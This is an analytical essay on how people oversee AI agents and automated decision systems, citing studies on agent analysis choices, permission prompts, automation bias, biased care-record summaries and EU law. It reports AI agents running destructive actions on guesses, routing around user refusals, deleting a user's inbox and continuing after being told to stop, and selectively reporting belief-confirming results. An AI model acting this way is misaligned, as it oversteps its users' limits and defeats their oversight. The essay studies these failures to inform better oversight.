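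Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that assigning an AI agent a belief can change the result it reports from the same data. Their agents investigated four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. The researchers gave each agent a short description of its supposed belief and told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then reported one of the hundred. On immigration, the agents estimated how much welfare support changes with each one-point rise in the immigrant share, and the estimates of agents with opposing beliefs differed by 2.0 percentage points. Human teams with opposing views had differed by 2.8 points on the same data. When the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship, the agents still differed by 0.8 points.

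The two studies are probably consistent. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap grew as they decided what to try next and again when they picked one model to report. A belief may therefore matter little in one quick analysis but a great deal after a hundred attempts. A user who mentions her opinion while asking for a thorough investigation could get that opinion back as a statistical finding.

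Checking the final report would rarely reveal this. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports, and most human reviewers found none in 31 of 40. The human reviewers often disagreed, so the pass rate is uncertain, but they passed reports from both sides of each question. The only flaw in many of these reports, if any, was that the agent had selected them, and a reader who sees one analysis can't tell how many others the agent rejected.

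Other studies are more reassuring. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) found that agents' estimates mostly stay close to the range of human conclusions, and that the disagreements mostly concern one concept. An agent may therefore be no less reliable than a human analyst, though a user who commissions one analysis from either will not learn what other analyses would have found. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) had 150 agents test six hypotheses on ten years of trading data for one fund, and found that a single choice of method could account for nearly all the variation. In such a case the user needs to hear only about that choice.

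Agents also make it cheap to find that choice. In Miao and colleagues' study, an analysis cost about $1.68 and took 15 minutes, so repeating it 20 times would cost about $34. Measuring outcome sensitivity is expensive when human teams have to redo the work, but agents make it affordable for many office tasks.

### Silent choices in long projects

Researchers who hand whole projects to agents have the same problem. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who use coding agents daily or almost daily, for runs lasting from under half an hour to more than 19 hours. The study had no control group, but all 12 had trouble working out what an agent had decided and why.

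One user discovered by accident that an agent had run an experiment on 20 samples instead of 2,000. For a percentage near 50%, the margin of error is about 22 points with 20 samples and about 2 points with 2,000, so the smaller experiment would usually have missed a real difference of ten points. Another user found that a single wrong if-statement had invalidated an entire experiment, and noticed only because they knew the field well enough to find the result suspicious. A third had confirmed that the agent followed the agreed plan, then found an error in how it had carried the plan out.

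These were mistakes, and a more capable agent should make fewer of them. Choosing which hypotheses to drop is different, because two good researchers might disagree about which direction deserves a week of work. One interviewee had watched an agent discard promising hypotheses with no visible reasoning. Another described "forks in the road" where the agent could have gone five ways and picked one as a matter of taste. Whoever is paying for the work would presumably want to be consulted on these choices.

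The interviews are a small sample of heavy users, so they can't show how often such things happen, but they do suggest that people respond sensibly to what they can see. All the interviewees delegated more when they could see an agent's decisions and less when they couldn't. One said that when the agent laid out the options with reasons, they took its top recommendation 80% of the time and chose something else the other 20%.

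### Cheap and popular by default

A request to buy headphones doesn't mention price, quality or working conditions in the factory, but the agent still has to choose a pair. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents favour when nobody tells them. The researchers built copies of six kinds of website, including a shop, a flight search and a property site, and had four agents from 2024 and 2025 carry out 14 tasks on them. In some runs, the instructions described a user's value, such as tradition, or preference, such as vegan food. In 55 usable runs, they described neither.

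Without guidance, the agents tended to choose cheap and popular products. The headphones they bought were on average at the 9th percentile of price, meaning that about nine in ten alternatives cost more. Milk was at the 28th percentile and shoes at the 42nd. When price didn't help them decide, they often chose a product with a high customer rating. These percentiles come from very few purchases, since the 55 runs amount to only about one for each agent and task, but the agents' written reasoning showed the same tendencies.

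An agent buying milk for a stranger can reasonably assume that the user wants to save money. That assumption is less reasonable when it buys headphones for someone who wears them eight hours a day, and it always puts the user's savings ahead of the interests of the farmer or factory worker. An agent with the opposite default would be no more neutral. But because millions of people may share the same few agents, a small bias towards cheap and already popular products could move more money than any one shopper's habits.

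Stating a value helped, but not reliably. Agents with a "frugal" user consistently bought the first headphones with a discount badge, even when comparable ones without a badge cost less. Agents whose user valued tradition sometimes wrote that they would look for a long-established café, then filtered by star rating and took the first result. Discount and bestseller badges also shortened the search. With a stated value, GPT-4o averaged 5.9 steps without badges and 2.6 with them. Users would not see any of this, or the position effects in shopping, on a confirmation page with one product and its price.

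### Guess, ask or stop

An agent that notices a gap in its instructions can guess or ask. Let q be the probability that its guess is wrong, L the loss if it is, and a the cost of interrupting the user. Asking is better when

q × L > a.

If there is a 10% chance that some of the pupils live outside the state and the surcharge would be $120, the expected loss is $12, which justifies a ten-second question. A 10% chance of overpaying 50 cents for a carton of milk is an expected loss of only 5 cents, and most people would rather not be asked about it. An agent that asked about everything would be useless, because forty questions at 30 seconds each take 20 minutes, and the user could have booked the trip herself in that time.

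The evidence suggests that agents guess too often when L is large. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on a simulated desktop computer. Thirty of the tasks were ambiguous or left out an important detail. In one, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder. The folder contains two scripts, and agents often pick one by its name and run it without reading it, which deletes all the files. Another model judged whether each agent formed a risky intention and whether it carried it out.

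| Model | Risky assumption or decision | Fully carried out |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 57% |
| o4-mini | 77% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77% | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 77% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63% | 37% |
| Computer-Use-Preview | 60% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57% | 47% |

The average rate was 74% for making risky assumptions and 43% for carrying them out. The two small models did little damage because they rarely finished anything. Claude Opus 4 made the fewest risky assumptions but carried out more of them than Claude Sonnet 4 did.

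These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably produced this behaviour. All nine models are also old by now. The finding about how to reduce the behaviour is more durable. Across all 90 tasks in the benchmark, which also covered harmful contexts and impossible goals, an instruction to pause and reflect before each step cut the rate of such intentions from 63% to 21% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84% to 44% for GPT-4.1.

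*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) used 69 families of tasks, modelled on real incidents in running software systems, to separate the reasons agents guess wrong. It varied how clear the user's intention was, how clearly the instruction identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. Agents in five widely used configurations, including versions of Claude Code and Codex, acted on the wrong target mainly when the instruction didn't make the target clear. Signs that a mistake would do more damage had only a weak effect on their behaviour. By the formula, L should matter as much as q. For example, a careful engineer who is unsure which of two databases the boss means will guess if both are test copies, but ask if one holds the customers' accounts.

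Agents differ greatly in how often they ask clarifying questions. *LHAW* (2026) takes well-specified tasks, removes details, and gives the agent a tool for questioning a simulated user who knows the full instruction. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran three models on tasks of this kind, set in a simulated company, for 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the task and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through, by which time an agent may have built half the work on a wrong assumption.

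A model that never asks questions must be guessing whenever it cannot infer a missing detail, and its users get no sign of when that happens. Asking more questions isn't better in itself, though, since some of the missing details may have been easy to infer.

### What a summary leaves out

Many people now first learn about a case from an AI summary. Summarising filters information, although it looks like the most harmless subtask because it neither decides nor recommends anything. A one-page summary of thirty pages of notes about a person has to omit most of what they contain. Unlike a content filter, a summary has no threshold that anyone can look up, and it can change the emphasis of what it keeps.

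Rickman (2025), a researcher at the London School of Economics, tested this on real social care records of 617 older people from a London local authority. He made a second version of each person's notes with the gender swapped, and four language models summarised both versions. According to the abstract of *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, two were 2024 models, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, and two were older models from the same companies. The test produced 29,616 pairs of summaries, or 48 per person, as reported in Technology Magazine's *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says*. Because only gender differed within a pair, any systematic difference between the summaries had to come from the model.

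Gemma showed the largest differences. Given otherwise identical notes about an 84-year-old who lived alone, it wrote that the man had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" and that the woman was "independent and able to maintain her personal care". Patient Safety Learning's *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long term care* (2025) reports that Gemma's summaries of men were more negative, used more direct language, and mentioned physical and mental health more often. Its summaries of women made their problems seem less severe and sometimes omitted details of their needs. Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any measure, and the two older models showed some.

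Some differences between a man's summary and a woman's could be medically justified, but it is hard to think of a medical reason to mention the same difficulty walking in one and not the other. Llama 3's results show that the difference was avoidable. A council that chose Gemma over Llama 3 because it was cheaper or easier to install would have made a choice that affected women's care, almost certainly without knowing it.

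Checking the woman's summary for false statements might not have helped, because she may well have managed her own washing and dressing, and the notes may have said so. The social worker would have to read the notes themselves to notice that the summary left out the woman's poor mobility, and the summary was supposed to make that reading unnecessary. She also never sees the man's summary, so she can't compare the two.

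Rickman measured the texts but didn't measure the care people received. A social worker who visits the woman at home will see how she walks, so the wording of the summary may not change her care. To measure outcome sensitivity, a council could give each social worker one summary from a pair at random, ask how many hours of care the person needs, and compare the averages. Ten hours a week for the man and eight for the woman would be a large effect, while a difference of a few minutes would mean the summaries differ in tone but have little effect on the hours assessed.

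The finding about Gemma is also dated. Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care* reports Google's reply that the model was already in its third generation. A newer version may not have the problem, but a council can't assume so, because Llama 3 and the Gemma version in the study came out in the same year and behaved quite differently. In LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care*, Rickman calls for rigorous bias tests of every such system. A council can use his method for this by swapping the gender, age or ethnicity in its own records whenever it changes models.

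### Developers' guidance

AI companies give their models written guidance for situations that no instruction covers. The most recent major revision of such guidance is OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from 29 October 2026. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI wants them to use good judgment in these situations while still following what people intend and accepting human oversight.

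Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to work out what people intend and prefer. Under new defaults, the model should follow relevant social norms and support people's ability to choose for themselves. Under the spec, models should also account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions and be truthful about what they do and what they are uncertain about.

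In the aquarium example, these aims conflict. An agent judging from context might use the resident price, because most pupils at a local school live nearby, while an agent deferring to the teacher's choice might ask first. A simpler option that is also truthful about the uncertainty is to give the resident price and add that it assumes all the children live in the state. The teacher could then correct the assumption before paying, without interrupting the agent's work.

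General values leave a lot to the model's training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in practice to the old one, which he considers a solid document. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Agents face harder choices, such as whether to mention the third-best reading of a question about tickets, far more often than obvious ones, such as whether to delete a stranger's files.

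OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully meet the updated Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to a Reuters report carried by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI更新《模型规范》*, 2026). The Spec therefore describes OpenAI's aims, and tests are needed to show what its agents do when their instructions don't cover a choice.

### Would a better model know?

The obvious objection is that models are improving quickly and already infer intentions well. A capable agent can allow for resident discounts, which public attractions often offer. With access to the teacher's email, it might find a class list with addresses and work out the exact price. People rely on human assistants to make this kind of inference all the time, and an assistant who needed every detail in writing would soon lose the job.

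Making agents better at inferring what users would choose would prevent more bad outcomes than most on-screen warnings. Suppose a project contains ten choices that matter to the user, and the agent has an 80% chance of making each one as she would. If the choices are independent, it gets all ten right only 11% of the time. At 98% per choice, it gets all ten right 82% of the time.

However intelligent the model, there is a limit to how accurately it can guess a user's situation. Two teachers could send the same message, with the same history and files, when one has a class of state residents and the other has just taken in pupils from another state. An agent that gives both the same price is wrong for one of them. If one such teacher in ten has pupils from outside the state, the best possible guess is still wrong 10% of the time. Only more information, which the teacher has, can reduce that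 figure.

An agent that remembers past conversations knows more of what its user knows. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that this memory raises privacy concerns and may fail when the user's circumstances suddenly change. A stored preference can become outdated, as the record at Minab did. Sometimes the user also has no preference yet for the agent to infer. She may discover that she would pay more for a morning visit only after seeing that the afternoon costs less.

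In these cases, showing the user a few alternatives before paying works better than guessing more accurately. The extra minutes are probably worthwhile for a research result or a large purchase, but not for a carton of milk. The agent can show only the alternatives it has recognised, however. It can easily mention the aquarium's separate price for non-residents, because the website lists it. If one of the pupils is afraid of the dark and half of the aquarium is unlit, the website may not indicate that this matters, and the teacher would have to think of it herself.

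## What a reviewer at the decision point can still catch

Reviewers let mistakes through for three reasons. A case may never reach them, such as a threat that a filter scores as harmless. It may reach them without the fact that matters, as the Minab target did. Or they may have the fact but lack the time to consider it, or have already accepted the machine's answer.

Training, rest and clearer screens help reviewers who are hurried or too trusting. They don't help with a case that never reaches them, and they make up for a missing fact only if the reviewer can find it elsewhere. Experiments on reviewers show how people cope with missing facts and limited attention, but they can't measure the loss of whole cases, because participants receive every case the researchers prepared.

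### Checking an agent's record of its work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that uses a web browser. The interface shows the user a trace, a running record of the agent's plan, actions, reasons and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

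In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One of nine attempts to put a pizza in a shopping basket went wrong, but ten of twelve attempts to compare annual passes with daily tickets for an aquarium did. In six of those ten, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right total. The agent had also assumed that the family lived outside the state. Two participants noticed that, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items and believed it, although the basket contained two.

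The traces were long and repetitive, so the researchers next wrote three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants then used the summaries to judge finished answers. They recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The comparison is rough because each summary was used for different tasks, and the checklist took the longest, at almost nine minutes per task. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely because it shows that the agent took a sensible step, such as reading the reviews, but not whether the agent read them properly.

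The last study compared the original interface with a new one that included the checklist and linked each item to the evidence in the trace. Participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the new interface, compared with 271 with the original. But the published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain in overall accuracy came from two correct answers that participants had rejected with the original interface. When participants missed an error, they were more confident in the answer with the new interface, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

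With so few people, the study could have missed a modest improvement. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task, which would reduce any difference between the interfaces. Still, there is good reason to expect the result, because the checklist followed the agent's own account, and a requirement that the account wrongly listed as met got a green tick. Displaying that account more clearly helps a reviewer find what it contains but can't correct its errors.

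### Permission prompts

A permission prompt takes much less work to review than a full trace because it concerns one action. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they answer such prompts and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People rarely exaggerate their own carelessness, so actual review is probably less careful than these figures suggest.

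Programmers sensibly review some requests more closely than others. About 77% look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% look harder at unexpected requests. Almost all (98%) are more willing to let an agent read files than to grant other kinds of access. They therefore check actions carefully but mostly let agents gather information with little scrutiny. Reading damages nothing, but it determines what information the agent has when it later proposes an edit.

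A refusal may also achieve less than it seems to. After one interviewee turned down several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want tools to let users reject a whole approach, not just one command.

Published approval rates are high and rising. Salerno and colleagues cite a rate of 93% for Claude Code from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The later figure is 97%, so refusals fell from 7% to 3%. The agent may have improved, or its users may have stopped reading the commands they approve. One way to find out is to plant a bad command and see whether users refuse it.

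In a test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic changed the text of one prompt in each session to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, and testers refused only six of the 116 it allowed. Adding a human check after the classifier would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

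Anthropic was making the case for its classifier. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so real users would probably do better. The drop during long sessions is harder to dismiss, although people who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

People did much better in an experiment by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the overreaching ones, taking about eight seconds per decision. Of these participants, 88% approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, about a third approved buying a lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet, and only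 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling.

Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes, since a person can welcome travel insurance she didn't request. Yan's prompts described each action in plain words, and there were only 18 of them. More than a third concerned overreach, so participants had reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, faced one bad command in a long series. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these conditions mattered most, but all of them plausibly help reviewers catch bad actions.

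Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for spending, publishing, deleting and private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action. Overall, they blocked only 40% of the overreach. Yan assigned some late recruits directly to this group, so the groups weren't fully randomized. But "ask" is less cautious than it sounds, because it postpones the decision until the agent has a specific proposal that looks useful.

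### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of whether language models trust software tools too much, describes two errors this bias causes in people: following wrong advice, and missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Either error can occur even when the reviewer has every fact she needs.

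In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimate in view. The advice improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases experts changed a correct estimate to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. The AI's figure carried almost as much weight in the final answer as the expert's own first estimate. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the advice less.

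Training may help too. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy a target to identify, then showed them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. The cadets handled the algorithm's advice better than a comparison group of 702 members of the public. The cadets had studied both military decisions and AI, but the researchers can't show that this was the cause. A survey with a median length of 12 minutes also says little about an officer approving her hundredth target of the night. (Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of officers having only seconds to judge each Lavender target were probably wrong.)

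In both experiments, people judged the case themselves before they saw any advice. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance, so reviewers who see the machine's answer first may well do worse. Explanations help mainly when checking the answer is much easier than doing the task. That fits the Magentic-UI participants, who tended to check the agent's arithmetic and miss errors elsewhere.

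A more accurate system can also make its reviewer less useful. Kahn and colleagues quote a review of earlier research, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose a system is wrong in 10% of cases and its reviewer catches half of the errors, leaving errors in 5% of cases. A better system is wrong in 2% of cases, but its reviewer has relaxed and catches only a tenth of the errors, leaving 1.8%. The better system is still clearly preferable, but its reviewer prevents errors in only 0.2% of cases, so she is not a major safeguard.

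Telling reviewers to distrust the machine is not a solution, because they may then reject correct output. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### Where review works

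Reviewers also refuse actions they should allow. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve each action refused about 6% of those the task required. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and 50 go too far, a reviewer with the same accuracy would block about 30 of the 50, along with about 56 of the 950 legitimate ones. The review would take her more than two hours. Leaving aside her time, it is worthwhile if allowing an action that goes too far does at least twice as much harm as refusing a legitimate one.

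An irreversible deletion easily meets that condition, but reading a file rarely does. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* also reports that irreversible actions make up a tiny fraction of what agents do. If they were 1% of the 1,000 proposals, the reviewer could spend a full minute on each of the ten and still save most of the two hours. This is good evidence for a human veto at that point, provided the prompt makes clear what will be lost. About a third of Yan's participants still approved a permanent deletion that nobody had asked for.

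The veto also has to stop the agent. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes building the checkpoint into the surrounding application, which pauses the work until a person responds, so that the restriction doesn't depend on the agent's compliance.

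Review also works when the mistake is visible in the proposal. A user knows whether she wants the world to hear that she is away from home, so she can judge a prompt about a public post without more information. The airport call, by contrast, looked helpful, and most people let it through. Experienced users seem to rely on spotting visible mistakes. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that they give Claude Code more freedom than new users, who let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. But Digital Watch notes that they also interrupt it more often when something seems unusual. They appear to have replaced routine approval with watching for anything unexpected, which works for errors that look unusual.

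Reviewers can catch errors that look normal if they have a source of information independent of the system. The operator in Tempe could see the road, and the pathologists could see the cells. The teacher knew where her pupils lived, although she needed a reason to think of it.

If an officer spends five minutes forming her own view of each target before she reads the file's conclusion, a day's 340 targets will take her more than 28 hours. Several officers could share the work, or the military could approve fewer targets.

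### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who spends the day approving an agent's steps gets tired and stops practising the underlying work, so she becomes less able to judge the rare step that needs her. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, agents may learn to write confident, simple plans that tired people approve.

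Some parts of this argument have stronger evidence than others. Anthropic's experiment directly supports the claim about fatigue. The evidence for lasting loss of skill comes partly from self-reports and from related activities, such as writing essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a risk but don't show that it has happened in a deployed agent.

A more common recommendation is to choose the decision points better. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from leading AI companies and government safety institutes, supported this in a consensus that followed a May 2026 meeting in Singapore. They recommend that people make decisions at defined intervention points, chosen based on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. People can also monitor the agent as it works, review its actions in batches or use other AI systems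 to help. Developers can relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

The two positions overlap a good deal. The Singapore contributors acknowledge approval fatigue, and Mitchell and colleagues also want explicit checks before consequential actions. But Mitchell and colleagues would add protections for reviewers, such as breaks, rotation, regular practice without AI, and a rule that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's. They also suggest planting known errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention, but warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance.

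Planted errors matter most when approvals help to decide how much freedom an agent gets. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, 20 of them dangerous, and reviewers refuse only the dangerous ones they catch. An alert reviewer who catches 17 will approve 98.3% of the proposals, while a tired reviewer who catches only one will approve 99.9%. The agent would look more reliable under the tired reviewer and so earn more freedom. Developers who want to relax approvals safely therefore need evidence of the agent's reliability that doesn't come from its reviewers.

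Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it works. The difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation, and experienced users' habit of interrupting at unusual moments may be an early form of it.

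### Human staffs have always filtered

Commanders and managers have never seen all the information behind their decisions. Intelligence officers select reports, assistants shorten them, and a minister may approve a policy after reading two pages. A defender of decision-point oversight can ask why software should make human approval meaningless if it meant something under those conditions.

This objection shows that approval can be meaningful even when somebody else has selected the material. People also make the same kinds of mistakes as software, as they did on the Vincennes and with the Minab record.

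The usual reply is that automation adds scale and speed and repeats the same error everywhere. Scale matters partly because it removes people who might notice something outside their instructions. An analyst looking for weapons who sees patients arriving with bedding may mention them to a colleague, but a filter that passes on only weapons and vehicles will leave them out. When 20 people with software do the work of 2,000, they can make far fewer of these chance observations. A capable model can describe everything in a video if somebody asks it to, so this limit isn't permanent.

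A commander can slow the process down, but then she loses much of what the software was supposed to provide. Human staffs also work too fast when their superiors demand it, so the software's speed worsens an existing problem.

The best part of the reply is that software repeats the same assumptions. Magentic-UI consistently treated the aquarium's visitors as coming from out of state, because residents had to tick a box. It consistently treated visitors to a children's museum, which listed all its prices on one page, as residents. Ten human assistants would probably not all have made the same assumptions. If two analysts each miss 10% of the civilians in a set of videos, and their mistakes are independent, together they will miss only 1%. Two copies of the same software will miss the same 10%, so checking with the second copy adds nothing.

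Human staffs also make partly correlated mistakes, since they share training, doctrine and records. An error that appears on every automated run is easier to reproduce, and one correction can remove it everywhere. Reviewers can also rerun an automated task with one instruction changed, whereas an army can't repeat last month's work that way with the same 2,000 people.

The comparison with human staffs therefore supports relying on filtered information only when the reviewer has the kind of control that good commanders have over their staff. Commanders can train their officers, learn their habits, question them about a brief and replace those who keep leaving out schools. By contrast, a person answering a permission prompt can usually only say yes or no.

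## Where law and weapons rules separate preparation from decision

A rule that requires a person to make a decision must specify where the decision begins. If it covers only the final step, an organisation can leave everything before that step to software and still comply. European judges and regulators have partly addressed this problem for loans, jobs and visas. Diplomats working on autonomous weapons have focused mostly on the last steps of an attack.

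### A credit score as a decision

A lender in Germany refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA gives its clients a score for how likely a person is to repay, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. The woman, called OQ in the court papers, asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and wanted some entries deleted as incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

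Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If SCHUFA was right that its software made no decisions, Article 22 didn't apply to it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023). It held that calculating a score is already an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that the regulation doesn't define "decision", but its preamble uses the word broadly enough to include a score. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, and the effect on OQ was significant because, according to the referring German court, banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

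They also wanted to close a gap that SCHUFA's view would have left. OQ could not have demanded that SCHUFA explain the logic, because SCHUFA did not make the decision. She could have asked the bank, but a bank generally doesn't know how the agency arrived at a score. Both companies would have had an honest reason not to answer, and OQ would have learned nothing about the step that led to her being refused the loan.

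The judgment doesn't ban credit scores. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether a German statute authorises SCHUFA's scoring. That court doubted that it does, because the statute regulates the use of scores but not their calculation.

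"Draws strongly" is close to the idea of a settled outcome, which a reviewer in practice almost never changes. The judges gave no percentage, and any percentage would depend heavily on which cases one counts. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank and 200 of them have low scores. The bank refuses 196 of those 200, and it refuses 240 of the remaining 800 for other reasons. Its staff have followed the score in 756 of the 1,000 cases, so the bank could say that they depart from it about a quarter of the time. But an applicant with a low score has only a 2% chance of getting a loan. The CJEU considered what happens to people with low scores, which seems right, since they are the ones who need protection.

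A refusal rate of 98% doesn't prove that the score caused the refusals. Loan officers who never saw the score might have refused 150 of the 200 people because of their income or debts. The score would then have caused the other 46 refusals, affecting 23% of the people with low scores. A bank could measure the score's effect by hiding it on a sample of files. The CJEU had no such figure and relied on the German court's finding about how banks behave.

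The reasoning is harder to apply when the same company ranks the applicants and does the hiring. An employer that uses its own ranking software knows how it works, so there is no gap between two companies to close. But the employer could still avoid Article 22 by calling the ranking mere preparation, which was the judges' other worry. The applicant in 31st place who had cared for a parent would therefore have a decent argument that the ranking was a decision about her, though she could make it only if she learned of the ranking.

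In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, companies could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision, which would make it easier for a lender to justify automated refusals. But the proposed wording did not define "decision" more narrowly, so it would not by itself undo the SCHUFA judgment.

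### Preparatory tasks in the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, regulates systems rather than individual decisions. Annex III classifies certain uses as high-risk, including screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and helping authorities examine visa applications. Providers of systems for these uses have duties on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Annex III does not list moderation filters or shopping agents, regardless of how much they decide.

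Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It gives four routes to the exemption. The provider must intend the system to do one of the following:

1. perform a narrow procedural task;
2. improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
3. detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
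4. perform a task that prepares for an assessment.

A system that profiles people, for instance by evaluating their reliability or performance at work, can never be exempt.

Some exemption of this kind is sensible. A program that turns scanned letters into text seldom affects who gets a job, and holding its developer to the same duties as the maker of a scoring system would cost a lot and protect few applicants. The fourth route is a problem because "preparatory" describes when a task happens, and an early task can still determine the result, as the filter did in the hospital case.

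Under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, human involvement does not change a system's classification, so an employer can't make a high-risk screening tool exempt by having a recruiter sign off on its output. Splitting a system into small parts doesn't help providers either, because the parts are assessed together, including when they are AI agents.

The rule on split systems is important because small losses add up. One agent might extract text from CVs, a second put it in a table, a third compare the table with the job advert, and a fourth write a summary for the recruiter. Each task sounds procedural, but if each agent drops the fact that matters for 5% of the applicants whose information still includes it, nearly one in five summaries will reach the recruiter without it.

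Under the draft, sorting material into fixed folders may be exempt, but ranking it or marking some of it "less useful" is not. A visa applicant might submit 40 documents, including a letter from her employer confirming that she has a job to return to. Software that puts the letter in an "employment" folder does roughly what a filing clerk would do. If it marks the letter "less useful", the officer may never open it, and may refuse the visa because he sees no evidence that she will go home.

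Even sorting documents into fixed folders can affect the outcome. If the software files each document correctly 98% of the time, only 45% of applicants with 40 documents will have all of them in the right folder. Misfiled documents hardly matter if the officer opens every folder, but they do if he skips the one called "other". Whether the sorting is harmless therefore depends partly on how the consulate works, which the software's provider may not know.

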